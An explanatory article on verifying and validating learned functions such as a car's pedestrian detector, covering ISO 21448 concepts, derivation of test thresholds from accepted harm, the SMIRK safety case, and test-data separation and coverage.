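# Verification and validation of learned functions: test goals, observation points and residual risk

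## What do verification, validation and residual risk mean for a learned function?

A learned function is a system component whose input-output behaviour comes from data. Engineers collect examples, choose a model (usually a neural network) and adjust its parameters until its outputs match the examples well enough. Nobody writes down the rules that turn an input into an output. Learned functions do much of the perception in automated vehicles, and they are also used in robots and medical imaging. Before a system that contains one goes into use, its makers need evidence that the system is safe enough, which they gather through verification and validation. These activities are older than machine learning, and they change when part of the system comes from data.

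The running example is a pedestrian detector in a car. A camera delivers images, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian and attaches a class label and a confidence value. A braking function then works out whether the car is about to hit the person and applies the brakes if so. Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), an industry white paper, describes three separate sets of such images: a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to check the fit during training, and a test set to measure performance afterwards. "Validation" has a narrow meaning there, so a good score on the validation set does not validate the car.

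In the wider engineering sense, verification is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a component or system meets its specified requirements. Validation is confirmation that it meets the needs of its intended use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as showing that engineers built the system correctly and validation as showing that they built the right system. For the detector, a requirement might be to find 99% of adults standing within 40 metres in daylight (illustrative figures). Measuring that rate on suitable images is verification. Validation concerns the people the car will actually meet, including those no requirement covers, such as a child in a carnival costume. A detector can therefore pass verification and still fail validation. Wood and colleagues give a small example of how a gap between requirements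 and needs can arise. Somebody has to decide whether a person on a Segway counts as a "person" or a "cyclist", and inconsistent labels degrade the network.

Both activities refer to a stated set of conditions, the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. These can be places, times or weather, or properties of the car, such as its speed or the range of its sensors. Suppose the example car's ODD is city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow or thick fog. The car then has to recognise when fog has become thick. If it uses another learned component to do this, that component will also make errors, as the National Academies point out, so in practice the car will sometimes misjudge whether it is within its ODD.

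Now suppose that the sun stands low behind a pedestrian in a pale coat, and the detector outputs no box even though nothing in the car has broken. ISO calls this circumstance a triggering condition, and the weakness it activates a functional insufficiency. The weakness may lie in the specification, if nobody thought of low sun, or in performance, if the camera and network cannot handle it. The braking function then receives no pedestrian detection, the car keeps its speed, and harm follows if the person is in its path and nobody regains control in time. ISO's own example is a false alarm, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Requirements for a detector therefore have to limit false alarms as well as misses.

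An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as failed hardware or software defects, on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers the remaining case, where everything works as built but the behaviour is still dangerous. ISO says this case is particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

Both standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are applied. For the detector, it depends on how often low sun and pale coats coincide in front of the car, how often the network then fails, and how badly people get hurt. It will not be zero, because the car will sometimes fail. Its makers will also know the failure rate only approximately. Wood and colleagues state that neither 100% reliability nor 100% confidence in a given level of reliability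 is possible, and they compare this with airbags and new medicines, whose residual risks society has long accepted. Deciding how much risk is too much is ultimately a moral judgement, and ISO's definition of unreasonable risk refers to "societal moral concepts". Developers turn that judgement into an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and then into a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour.

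### Why ordinary software practice does not carry over

Conventional safety-critical software starts from a written specification. Programmers implement it, colleagues review the source code, and testers check each unit and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research literature and held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks. A network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a reviewer learns nothing by reading them. Code coverage is also uninformative, because a typical image network runs the same few operations on every picture. A single photograph can therefore exercise nearly all of the code without showing how the detector will behave on the next one.

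Specification is a more fundamental problem. Nobody can formally define "there is a pedestrian in this image" in terms of pixel values, so the data has to serve as the specification. The National Academies note that such a specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming that the function is smooth, so that an input between two training examples produces an output between theirs. This assumption is harmless for a thermostat tested at 20 and 21 degrees, but it is hard even to define what lies between two images.

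It is also often false. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers placed on real objects, and with image changes far too small to mislead a person. The National Academies report that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70% on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark for resistance to such attacks. Mathematical methods can certify that certain small pixel changes do not change the output, but they cover restricted classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Wood and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, performance tends to shift under minor changes in the distribution of inputs. They also warn that networks tend to assign high confidence in unclear situations, because their training labels were all confident.

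Engineers would normally respond by testing the component's parts separately. In a brake controller, for example, they can test the routine that reads the wheel sensors separately from the one that computes brake pressure. A network can't be divided this way, because it has no block of parameters that handles "dusk" and can be tested alone. Wood and colleagues therefore hold that learned components need testing as a whole, which increases the effort. They recommend a modular architecture around the network, which allows the parts outside it to be tested separately. Their guidance leaves out "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into control commands. They also cite the "non-deterministic behavior" of machine learning as a difficulty. That seems the weakest of their reasons, since a network with fixed parameters ordinarily gives the same output for the same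 input. The problem is that nobody can predict the output for an input not yet tried.

Training minimises an average error over the examples. Unless developers build safety into that measure, missing a pedestrian at ten metres may count no more than missing one at eighty. Statistical learning also sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and it can learn the wrong feature. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for bears. A pedestrian detector can have a high average score despite these problems, and much of its residual risk lies in the rare cases.

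### Four steps and four kinds of scenario

The white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* set out a framework for such systems. Eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Intel and Baidu, produced it and presented it as a non-binding contribution to future standards. A later ISO technical report, ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), has almost the same headings as the white paper, including the annex on neural networks. ISO withdrew the report in April 2025 in favour of a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). The specification adds formal objectives and requirements, states the developer's assumptions about things outside the driving system, and revises the annex on the safety of artificial intelligence. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development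 when it was published. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025.

The white paper's framework is based on dividing scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know the scenario and whether the system behaves safely in it. A scenario is a sequence of traffic situations over a span of time. For the example car, an adult on a zebra crossing at noon is known and safe. A person half hidden by a parked van may be known and unsafe, if tests have shown late detection. The case of the low sun and the pale coat is unknown and unsafe until somebody comes across it. Unknown and safe scenarios are those the car would handle correctly but nobody has checked.

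Wood and colleagues then describe four steps, adapted from the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448.

1. Safety by design. Developers define the function, analyse its risks and improve the definition where they find weaknesses. For the detector this might mean adding a lidar (a laser distance sensor), restricting the ODD, or specifying that the training images must include people at night and in bad weather. The step enlarges the known safe area.
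2. Verification of requirements. Tests and simulations run through the known scenarios. Where the car fails, as behind the parked van, developers change the design and test again, and the known unsafe area shrinks.
3. Statistical validation. The verified system faces situations that it would be likely to meet in everyday driving, some arranged and some arising by chance. Nobody can foresee every combination of sun angle and clothing, so the argument has to be statistical and cover scenarios that no one has listed. This is the step aimed at the unknown unsafe area.
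4. Field monitoring. After release the manufacturer watches the fleet for scenarios that earlier steps missed, and issues updates.

A dangerous scenario thus usually goes from unknown to known when it is discovered, and then from unsafe to safe after a repair. Most discoveries come from validation and monitoring, while repairs send the work back to design. A statistical claim holds only for the version tested, so any change requires repeating the validation tests it may have affected. Wood and colleagues advise keeping changes to a minimum once validation has begun.

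The diagram of areas has limits, especially for a learned function. Its areas represent numbers of scenarios, while risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how bad the outcome is. Removing a hundred rare scenarios may therefore lower the residual risk less than removing one common one. The label "known and safe" also doesn't guarantee safety throughout a category. Testers have seen the detector succeed on some images of adults on zebra crossings, but it may still fail on the next one.

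### Five challenges

The white paper covers cars at levels 3 and 4 of the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering association. A level 3 car drives itself but needs a person to take over on request, while a level 4 car needs no such person within its ODD. Wood and colleagues divide the verification and validation of these cars into five challenges.

The largest challenge is to demonstrate safety statistically when no driver is supervising. Testers of a driver-assistance system can concentrate on selected worst cases because a human handles the rest. Without that human, they must test the other cases too, and the standard is what the white paper calls a positive risk balance, meaning fewer crashes on average than with a human driver. Driving enough miles to show this directly is impractical. The second challenge is that Level 3 still depends on a human taking over,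 and long use of automation may dull the attention that a takeover needs. The third is that some scenarios do not yet exist in traffic, such as encounters between automated cars of different makes, or pedestrians stepping out in front of automated cars because they have learned that the cars always stop.

The fourth challenge is the variety of configurations, each of which needs verification and validation. For example, a garage may replace a damaged camera with one that sits at a slightly different angle, in a car whose software has changed twice since the release. The white paper proposes tracing every altered line of code to the capabilities it affects and testing those. This works for hand-written software, but retraining a detector can alter parameters throughout the network, so the change can't be traced to particular capabilities. A team that adds pictures of people with umbrellas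 to the training data must therefore check again that the car still detects children at dusk.

The white paper has the least to offer on the fifth challenge, machine learning itself. It calls for a safe design process in addition to testing, and refers to an appendix that opens with a disclaimer that it "does not provide a complete solution".

### Where the tests take place

Tests differ in how much of the car and its surroundings is real. They also differ in whether the surroundings react to what the car does, as they do in a closed-loop test.

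| Platform | Set-up | Use for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Vehicle software runs on a development computer; a simulated car and street react to its decisions | Thousands of variations of a person crossing, braking included |
| Hardware in the loop | The software runs on the car's own control unit; the surroundings remain simulated | Timing, and behaviour when testers inject a fault |
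| Reprocessing of recordings | Recorded sensor data feeds the software or the control unit; its decisions cannot change the recording | Comparing a new network version with the old one on the same drives |
| Driver in the loop | A person sits in a simulator, or in a car with virtual stimuli | Whether the driver reacts in time when the car hands over control |
| Proving ground | The complete car runs on a closed track, with a human or robot driver | Braking for a soft dummy that moves into the lane |
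| Open road | The complete car drives in real traffic that testers control only in part | Real people, light and weather, and events that nobody planned |

Each test platform leaves something out. Reprocessing recorded drives costs little and uses real images, but if the new detector finds a pedestrian half a second earlier, the car in the recording still brakes at the original time. Reprocessing therefore tests perception but gives little evidence of how the drive would have continued. Wood and colleagues give heavy fog as an example of a condition that neither proving grounds nor simulation covers well, because testers cannot reproduce it on a proving ground and simulating it relies on an imperfect model of how the sensors behave in fog. The remaining option is the open road, where missing a pedestrian endangers a real person. A safety driver therefore takes over before the system fails,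 which ends the test, and engineers have to reconstruct from the recording whether the car would have stopped.

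## How should the test goals be set?

Before running a test on any platform, engineers must decide which result will count as a pass. A simple rule from machine-learning practice is to require high accuracy on the test set, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors are dangerous. Suppose the pedestrian detector finds the person in 99% of 10,000 test images, which come from 500 encounters of two seconds each at ten images per second (invented figures). The 100 misses could be single images spread over 100 people. The detector then finds each person in the next image, a tenth of a second later, and the car still brakes in time. But the score would also be 99% if the detector missed five people in all 20 of their images. Nor does the score show how far away the people were, whether they stood in the road, or how closely the images resemble the streets where the car will drive.

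Accuracy helps researchers compare networks, but Gauerhof (2024) argues in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that such comparisons are no basis for a safety argument. The best method available may still not be good enough, and a function with lower average performance may be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

### The parts of a test goal

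Wood and colleagues plan tests with a checklist of questions. "Why" and "how well" define the test goal, "what" is the object under test, "how" is the technique for choosing test cases, and "where" is the platform. The answers to "who" and "when" are the same as for ordinary driver assistance. They want developers to quantify the goal of every test case, including the criteria for stopping and resuming, and to keep that goal consistent with the safety argument for the whole car. The table applies the checklist to the detector, again with invented figures.

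| Part | Question | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard addressed | Why | The car hits a pedestrian because no detection arrives in time |
| Object under test | What | Network version 7, after compression, with the production camera |
| Conditions | How | Encounters drawn at random from drives across the whole ODD |
| Platform | Where | Recorded drives, reprocessed on the car's own control unit |
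| Metric | How well | Share of encounters with no detection while the car can still stop |
| Threshold | How well | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence | How well | 95% |
| Stopping rule | How well | 3,000 encounters, fixed beforehand; one missed encounter fails the version |

Each hazard needs its own test goal. If developers lower the confidence value at which the network reports a box, it misses fewer people but raises more false alarms, so a single combined score can hide too many errors of one kind. The network under test also needs an exact description, because developers usually shrink it after training to fit the car's computer, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Wood and colleagues warn that the choice of shrinking method considerably affects robustness. Test results for the original network therefore don't count for the shrunken version in the car.

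The white paper by Wood and colleagues lists performance measures for neural networks, including false positive and false negative rates, mean average precision and intersection over union. Mean average precision summarises what share of the reported boxes are right and what share of the objects the network finds, across all confidence settings. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The paper also lists robustness to disturbed images, response time, and performance on unseen data within the ODD. These measures describe the network but don't give a rate of harm, so someone has to work out what value of each would make the car safe enough. The white paper advises "special care" in this step but gives no method for it.

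The test goal needs a stopping rule. Without one, a team whose detector misses a person near the end of the planned run could keep testing until the average looks good again, which gives an unsafe version several chances to pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter rule based on the example in ISO 21448. The team fixes the amount of testing in advance, from the threshold and the confidence level, and a single hazardous event before the end fails the test. The team may not extend the run. Depending on how severe the event could have been, it has to modify the system and start a new test.

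### Choosing how much harm to accept

A threshold for a safety goal should follow from the acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 lists four principles that can justify an acceptance criterion, each comparing the new risk with a different baseline.

Under "as low as reasonably practicable", developers have to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk justifies, so they need studies of what further measures are feasible. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a technology may add only a small fraction to the risk of death that a person already faces, using the age group in which that risk is lowest. A positive risk balance, the white paper's standard, compares harm with and without the system. The fourth principle, known by the French abbreviations GAME and GAMAB, requires the new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. Betschinske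 and colleagues know of only one alternative in the literature, "Effectively No Fleet Incidents".

These principles can lead to opposite verdicts on the same car. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and that automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians (invented figures). The risk balance is positive because total deaths fall from 100 to 60. But pedestrian deaths rise from 30 to 40, so the cars would fail an "at least as good" test applied to pedestrians alone. If a second sensor at modest cost would prevent half of the 40 pedestrian deaths, the cars also fail the "reasonably practicable" test, regardless of the overall balance. Minimum endogenous mortality can be the most lenient of the four principles for a small fleet, because fifty trial cars add almost nothing to any resident's yearly risk, even if each car is far more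 dangerous per kilometre than a human driver.

The choice of principle therefore matters as much as any later calculation. For the pedestrian detector, it is sensible to combine a ceiling from the risk balance, calculated separately for pedestrians, with a duty to reduce the risk further where a practicable measure exists. "At least as good as existing systems" is hard to apply to the first system of its kind, because nothing comparable exists.

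ISO's worked example limits how often an emergency braking system may brake for no reason. It divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. The system must not brake without cause more often than once per that distance. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, because a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent. They point out that the criterion is partly too strict, because most unnecessary braking doesn't end in a collision, and partly too lenient, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. The standard allows an additional safety factor.

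### From accepted harm to a miss probability

An accepted rate of injuries is not yet a goal for a detector. ISO 21448 closes part of the gap with a decomposition, which Betschinske and colleagues write as

A = R × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A is the accepted rate of harm, and R is the rate of hazardous behaviour (HB) that would produce it. P(E|HB) is the exposure, which is the probability that when the behaviour occurs, it could hurt someone in the circumstances. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can control the situation, and P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is as severe as the harm in the criterion. Dividing A by the three probabilities gives the allowed rate R.

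Suppose the example car's hazardous behaviour is failing to react to a nearby pedestrian because perception did not report the person in time. All the following numbers are invented.

1. The acceptance criterion is one serious injury per 100 million kilometres from this cause.
2. Of the pedestrians whom the car misses, 2% are in its path. The others are on the pavement or have already crossed.
3. In half of those cases nobody averts the collision, for example by jumping aside.
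4. Of the resulting collisions, 40% cause serious injury.
5. The three probabilities multiply to 0.004, or 1 in 250. The car may therefore miss one pedestrian per 400,000 kilometres.
6. The car meets 2.5 pedestrians per kilometre, which makes one million encounters in 400,000 kilometres. The allowed miss probability is one in a million per encounter.

Step 6 uses another relation from ISO 21448: the rate of hazardous behaviour equals the rate of triggering events multiplied by the probability of failure at each event. Engineers can estimate these two factors separately, with different methods. If they know the encounter rate and the miss probability with 97.5% confidence each, they can claim at least 95% confidence in the result. They also have to define an encounter consistently. A team that counts only people in the road has already allowed for exposure, so applying the 2% again would make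 the goal fifty times too loose.

Betschinske and colleagues report several weaknesses of the decomposition, partly from earlier work by Putze and colleagues. It assumes a simple chain in which each step depends only on the one before. It covers only one hazardous behaviour, so if late braking or a wrong position estimate can injure the same pedestrian, the accepted rate must be divided among all these behaviours. The probabilities can also depend on the system, because a car that slows down near schools changes both how often it endangers children and how badly it injures them. The formula has no confidence levels for its three factors, even though the allowed miss probability halves if 4% of missed pedestrians are in the car's path rather than 2%.

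The step from encounters to images is even less certain. A two-second encounter yields 20 images, and the car fails to react in time only if the detector misses the person in every image taken while braking would still help, which may be nearly all 20. If misses in successive images were independent, a detector that missed the person in half of all images would miss all 20 with a probability of about one in a million, which would meet the goal. But misses are not independent, because the low sun and the pale coat are present in every image. If the detector sees the person either in all images of an encounter or in none, the allowed miss rate per image is also one in a million. Per-image accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of safety until somebody has measured how misses cluster.

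### Dividing the goal among components and conditions

No feasible test of a camera network alone could confirm a rate of one miss in a million encounters, but the goal applies to the car's perception as a whole. If the car also has a lidar with its own detector, and reacts when either reports a person, the goal allows each to miss one encounter in 1,000, provided that they fail independently. The threshold in the table above comes from this calculation. Independence is a strong assumption. If the lidar misses 5% of the people whom the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the joint miss rate is 50 times too high, even though each component passes its own test. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require an analysis of shared failure causes when redundancy is used in this way. They also mention the beta-binomial, a statistical model that allows for dependent sensor errors.

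The goal can also be divided by driving conditions. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a method that divides it by both component and driving conditions. The method breaks acceptable risk down into performance targets for each learned component in the perception chain. It then splits the input space into areas using a fine-grained description of the ODD, called the μODD, and distributes the test effort across these areas in proportion to risk. It also relates the required coverage and confidence to safety integrity levels, the graded classes of reliability that safety standards use.

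An invented example shows why test effort should follow the risk. Suppose 80% of encounters happen in ordinary daylight, 18% at night and 2% in low sun. Miss rates of 0.5, 2 and 12 per 1,000 respectively would average 1 per 1,000 overall. A random sample of 3,000 encounters would include only about 60 in low sun, and even if all 60 were successes, a true miss rate of nearly 5% would remain possible. To confirm the limit of 12 per 1,000, the team needs about 250 low-sun encounters and has to seek them out.

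In the example, the car can meet the overall goal even though it is 24 times as likely to miss a person in low sun as in daylight. Developers who find this unacceptable need to set a maximum risk for each area as well as an average over all of them. Finer divisions make such differences visible, but each new area needs enough encounters to test it.

### Several test sets, each with a purpose

Splitting by condition still leaves questions that can't be answered by sampling ordinary driving, such as what happens when a supplier changes the camera. A 2021 paper by Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues, which Gauerhof's thesis reprints, concludes that a perception network needs several test sets, each with its own purpose, and describes eight of them.

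| Test set | What it shows about the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Standard test set | Average performance |
| Invariance in the domain | Whether performance holds as clothing, weather and road type vary systematically, mostly in synthetic images |
| Corner cases of the network | Behaviour on rare real images that the network finds difficult |
| Corner cases of the system | How the detector affects the car's behaviour in rare critical situations, in closed-loop simulation |
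| Vision hazards | Behaviour under known optical difficulties such as glare |
| Input perturbations | Whether detection survives small changes to real images, such as a shift or partial occlusion |
| Controlled shift | Whether performance survives a modest change in the data, such as another camera |
| Consistency in time and space | Whether detections stay coherent through a sequence of images |

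The paper's mapping of test sets to safety concerns shows that the standard set addresses none of them. The paper still calls this set a minimal requirement, since without it even the average performance is unknown. It also cites a study of stereo vision in which algorithms with better average performance did not necessarily handle specified hazards better. Some tests should make the network fail. When an image is too dark to interpret, the right result is a low confidence value, so the goal for that test concerns the confidence value rather than the detection rate.

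According to Abrecht and colleagues, a network has to meet the acceptance criteria on each test set individually, so a high average can't make up for failing one set. They leave the numbers to each application. The numbers will also mean different things on different sets. A collection of glare images contains far more glare than the road does, so its failure rate can't go straight into the risk calculation. Only a set that reflects real driving, or one whose results engineers reweight by how often each condition occurs, supports a claim about how often the car will miss someone.

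### SMIRK: a complete example

Manufacturers rarely publish their test goals, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides a complete safety case for a learned component, with the code and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its developers followed AMLAS, a process from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for a machine-learning component.

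When the radar reports an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data by compressing and reconstructing the area around the detection. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK treats the input as unfamiliar and rejects the detection. Otherwise, it brakes with full force. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow and covers only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

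The hazard analysis for SMIRK found two dangers. Missing a pedestrian is very severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking when no pedestrian is there can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The requirements therefore limit misses to 7% and false positives to 0.1%. Borg and colleagues took the required detection accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in a feasibility analysis that it suited SMIRK.

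The simulator supplied eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and one shape, used two figures for internal tests, and kept three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model led the verification, which used 208,884 images.

| Measure on the verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
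|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its limits for speed and position error (12.8 cm at worst, against 50 cm allowed). Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the anomaly detector meets all requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows the detector to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, so it passed the test without meeting the requirement.

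The anomaly detector was necessary because the pedestrian detector alone produced too many false positives. The developers had set its confidence threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on the development data, but the rate was 0.42% on the internal test images and 0.21% on the verification images. On the verification images, adding the anomaly detector removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car.

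The additional misses were also concentrated on one figure, the construction worker. He is the only man in the verification data, where misses in the slice labelled "male pedestrians" rose from 54 to 2,600. For the man in the internal test data, who wears business casual clothes, misses rose only from 99 to 109. The likely cause is therefore the workwear, which was absent from the anomaly detector's training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether. The log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children, partly visible pedestrians and the anomaly detector's weakness at close range, but not the construction worker.

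The weakest slice was people only partly in the picture because they were entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector alone missed 165 of 1,031, and SMIRK with the anomaly detector missed 226, or 22%. Borg and colleagues describe this as an expected difficulty and record it in the log. They recalculated the main requirements separately for children and showed that SMIRK met them within the specified distances. They did not do this for partly visible people, for whom SMIRK would have failed the 7% limit. Abrecht and colleagues require each set to pass individually, and under that rule this slice would have stopped the release.

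The definitions of the metrics matter as much as the limits. SMIRK's "correct detections per image" divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would fail the 93% limit if more than 7% of the test images had no pedestrian. SMIRK also counts any predicted box with an IoU below 0.5 as a false positive, even if the box lies on a real person. About half of the 330 false positives on the verification images were children, for whom braking would have been right. But on the internal test images, nearly all were cones and spheres, so ghost braking was a real danger there.

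The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. A perfect detector would not have prevented either collision. In one, a person starting 20 metres away ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely reduced its speed. In the other, the person started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting them. SMIRK passed all the scenarios with geometric shapes and all the repeats with slightly altered numbers.

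These tests are weak evidence that SMIRK brakes reliably for the construction worker. He appears in four scenarios, or eight with the repeats, and SMIRK braked each time. Eight successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 30%. The image counts are much larger, but the roughly 69,000 images in the "male" slice all show one simulated man.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

A sceptic could argue, with some evidence, that developers choose thresholds they know they can meet. The white paper advises mapping safety goals to "measurable and reachable" performance indicators. SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in a guidance document, and the safety case doesn't connect it to an injury rate. The limit for five-image sequences was three times looser in the test than in the specification. The same thing happens for the whole car. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual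 calculation requires an infeasible amount of test driving for higher levels of automation. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that a level 3 car needs about as much real-world testing as existing driver assistance. Wood and colleagues had proposed this in 2019 in almost the same words, and neither document derives the amount from a risk target.

A test goal that nobody can reach is useless for engineering. That is a good reason to change the design, but it doesn't justify moving the threshold or changing the accepted harm. If a camera network cannot achieve one miss in 1,000 encounters, the developers can add a sensor, lower the speed or remove low sun from the ODD, and each of these changes the derivation of the goal openly.

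Deriving a test goal shows which judgements it depends on. Anyone who distrusts the threshold of one in 1,000 can ask for the evidence that only 2% of missed pedestrians are in the car's path, or that camera and lidar fail independently, and can recalculate the goal with other values. Choosing the acceptance criterion is still a moral decision, but it becomes a single, visible decision about injuries rather than a percentage hidden in a test specification. The derived goal is less precise than it looks, because multiplying three or four uncertain factors could easily make it wrong by a factor of ten. Developers should therefore publish a range and test against its strict end.

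A threshold is also harder to loosen if the team fixes it before testing and outside engineers apply it. SMIRK had independent testers, but the looser limit was still accepted. Readers can find the discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published both the requirement and the result.

The objection therefore holds for SMIRK's numbers, which are useful for comparing versions but do not show that the system is safe enough. It is much weaker against a threshold derived from an accepted rate of harm using factors that others can check.

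## Which tests find failures, and when is coverage sufficient?

A test goal sets how many errors a team will accept. Whether the test finds the errors that exist depends on which images it contains and whether the developers have already used them to build the network.

### Keeping the test data separate

The training, validation and test sets of the pedestrian detector usually come from one collection. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021), in *Testing ML-based Systems*, count even the test set as part of building the model, because developers use it to check whether the network performs well on new data. They want a further testing stage that is technically and organisationally separate from development. For this stage, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe a verification set that the team produces independently of the training data.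 It may include deliberately chosen cases, such as several hundred encounters in low sun, which would be out of place in the training data. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for enough coverage and no overlap with the learning data.

Training and test data can easily overlap by accident. Suppose the team has 20 images of each encounter and randomly assigns 80% of all images to training. For any test image, the probability that none of the other 19 images of the same person went into training is 0.2^19, which is practically zero. Nearly every test image then has a near-duplicate in the training set, and a network that has only memorised those people scores well. The team should split the data by encounter, and preferably by drive, because two encounters on the same street share details such as a parked van and the position of the sun.

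A stricter split of this kind exposed SMIRK's weakness with the construction worker. If its developers had split the images of all the simulated figures at random, his workwear would have been in the training data and the weakness would probably have stayed hidden.

Information also leaks when a team uses the same test set repeatedly. A detector that truly misses one person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the team submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team reuses the same encounters, the developers also learn which people the last version missed and can train the next one on similar images, so the score rises faster than the detector improves.

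Wrong labels also distort the result, and their effects don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people appear in the test images and the detector misses 20 of them, or 2 per 1,000. The annotators overlooked 50 people, including 12 whom the detector also missed, because a person barely visible against the sun is hard for both to detect. The measured result is then 8 misses among 9,950 labelled people, or 0.8 per 1,000, and the detector passes a limit of 1 per 1,000. Many teams save effort by rechecking only the images where the labels and the detector's output disagree. This corrects cases where the detector was wrongly counted as making an error, but leaves the 12 shared errors in place, so the team also needs to recheck a random sample of images or use a second source such as lidar.

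### Covering the conditions on the road

Testers of ordinary software save effort by dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the program should treat alike, and testing a few members of each, usually including the boundaries. If a braking function uses one formula for all speeds from 10 to 50 km/h, three tests will probably expose an error in it. This method assumes that either all inputs in a class trigger a failure or none does, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) states. Neural networks violate this assumption because two images that look identical to a person can produce different outputs. "Adult on a zebra crossing at noon" is still a useful class, but the team has to sample it many times.

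To find the classes, engineers need a systematic description of the ODD. A scheme from German research on automated driving sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers:

1. the layout of the road
2. roadside structures, signs and signals
3. temporary changes, such as roadworks
4. moving objects, including pedestrians
5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as map data and radio messages

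The layers work as a checklist. The third one, for example, might have prompted SMIRK's developers to think of workwear.

Testing can start with one attribute at a time. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes tests with a driving simulator that researchers had modified to record the attributes of every scene. They moved a single pedestrian around an otherwise unchanged street and scored the network at each position. The network did better on near pedestrians than on distant ones, as expected, but the pattern wasn't symmetrical, so something besides distance affected its performance. The article warns that a low score for one attribute may come from a combination of attributes, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

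Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four attributes of an encounter (light, clothing, type of person and view) with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of one attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. The four attributes form six pairs, each with nine combinations of values, so there are 54 value pairs to cover. Each test covers six, so nine tests are enough if no value pair occurs twice. The following nine tests achieve this.

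| Test | Light | Clothing | Person | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight | Pale | Adult | Full |
| 2 | Daylight | Dark | Child | At the image edge |
| 3 | Daylight | Patterned | Wheelchair user | Half hidden by a van |
| 4 | Low sun | Pale | Child | Half hidden by a van |
| 5 | Low sun | Dark | Wheelchair user | Full |
| 6 | Low sun | Patterned | Adult | At the image edge |
| 7 | Night | Pale | Wheelchair user | At the image edge |
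| 8 | Night | Dark | Adult | Half hidden by a van |
| 9 | Night | Patterned | Child | Full |

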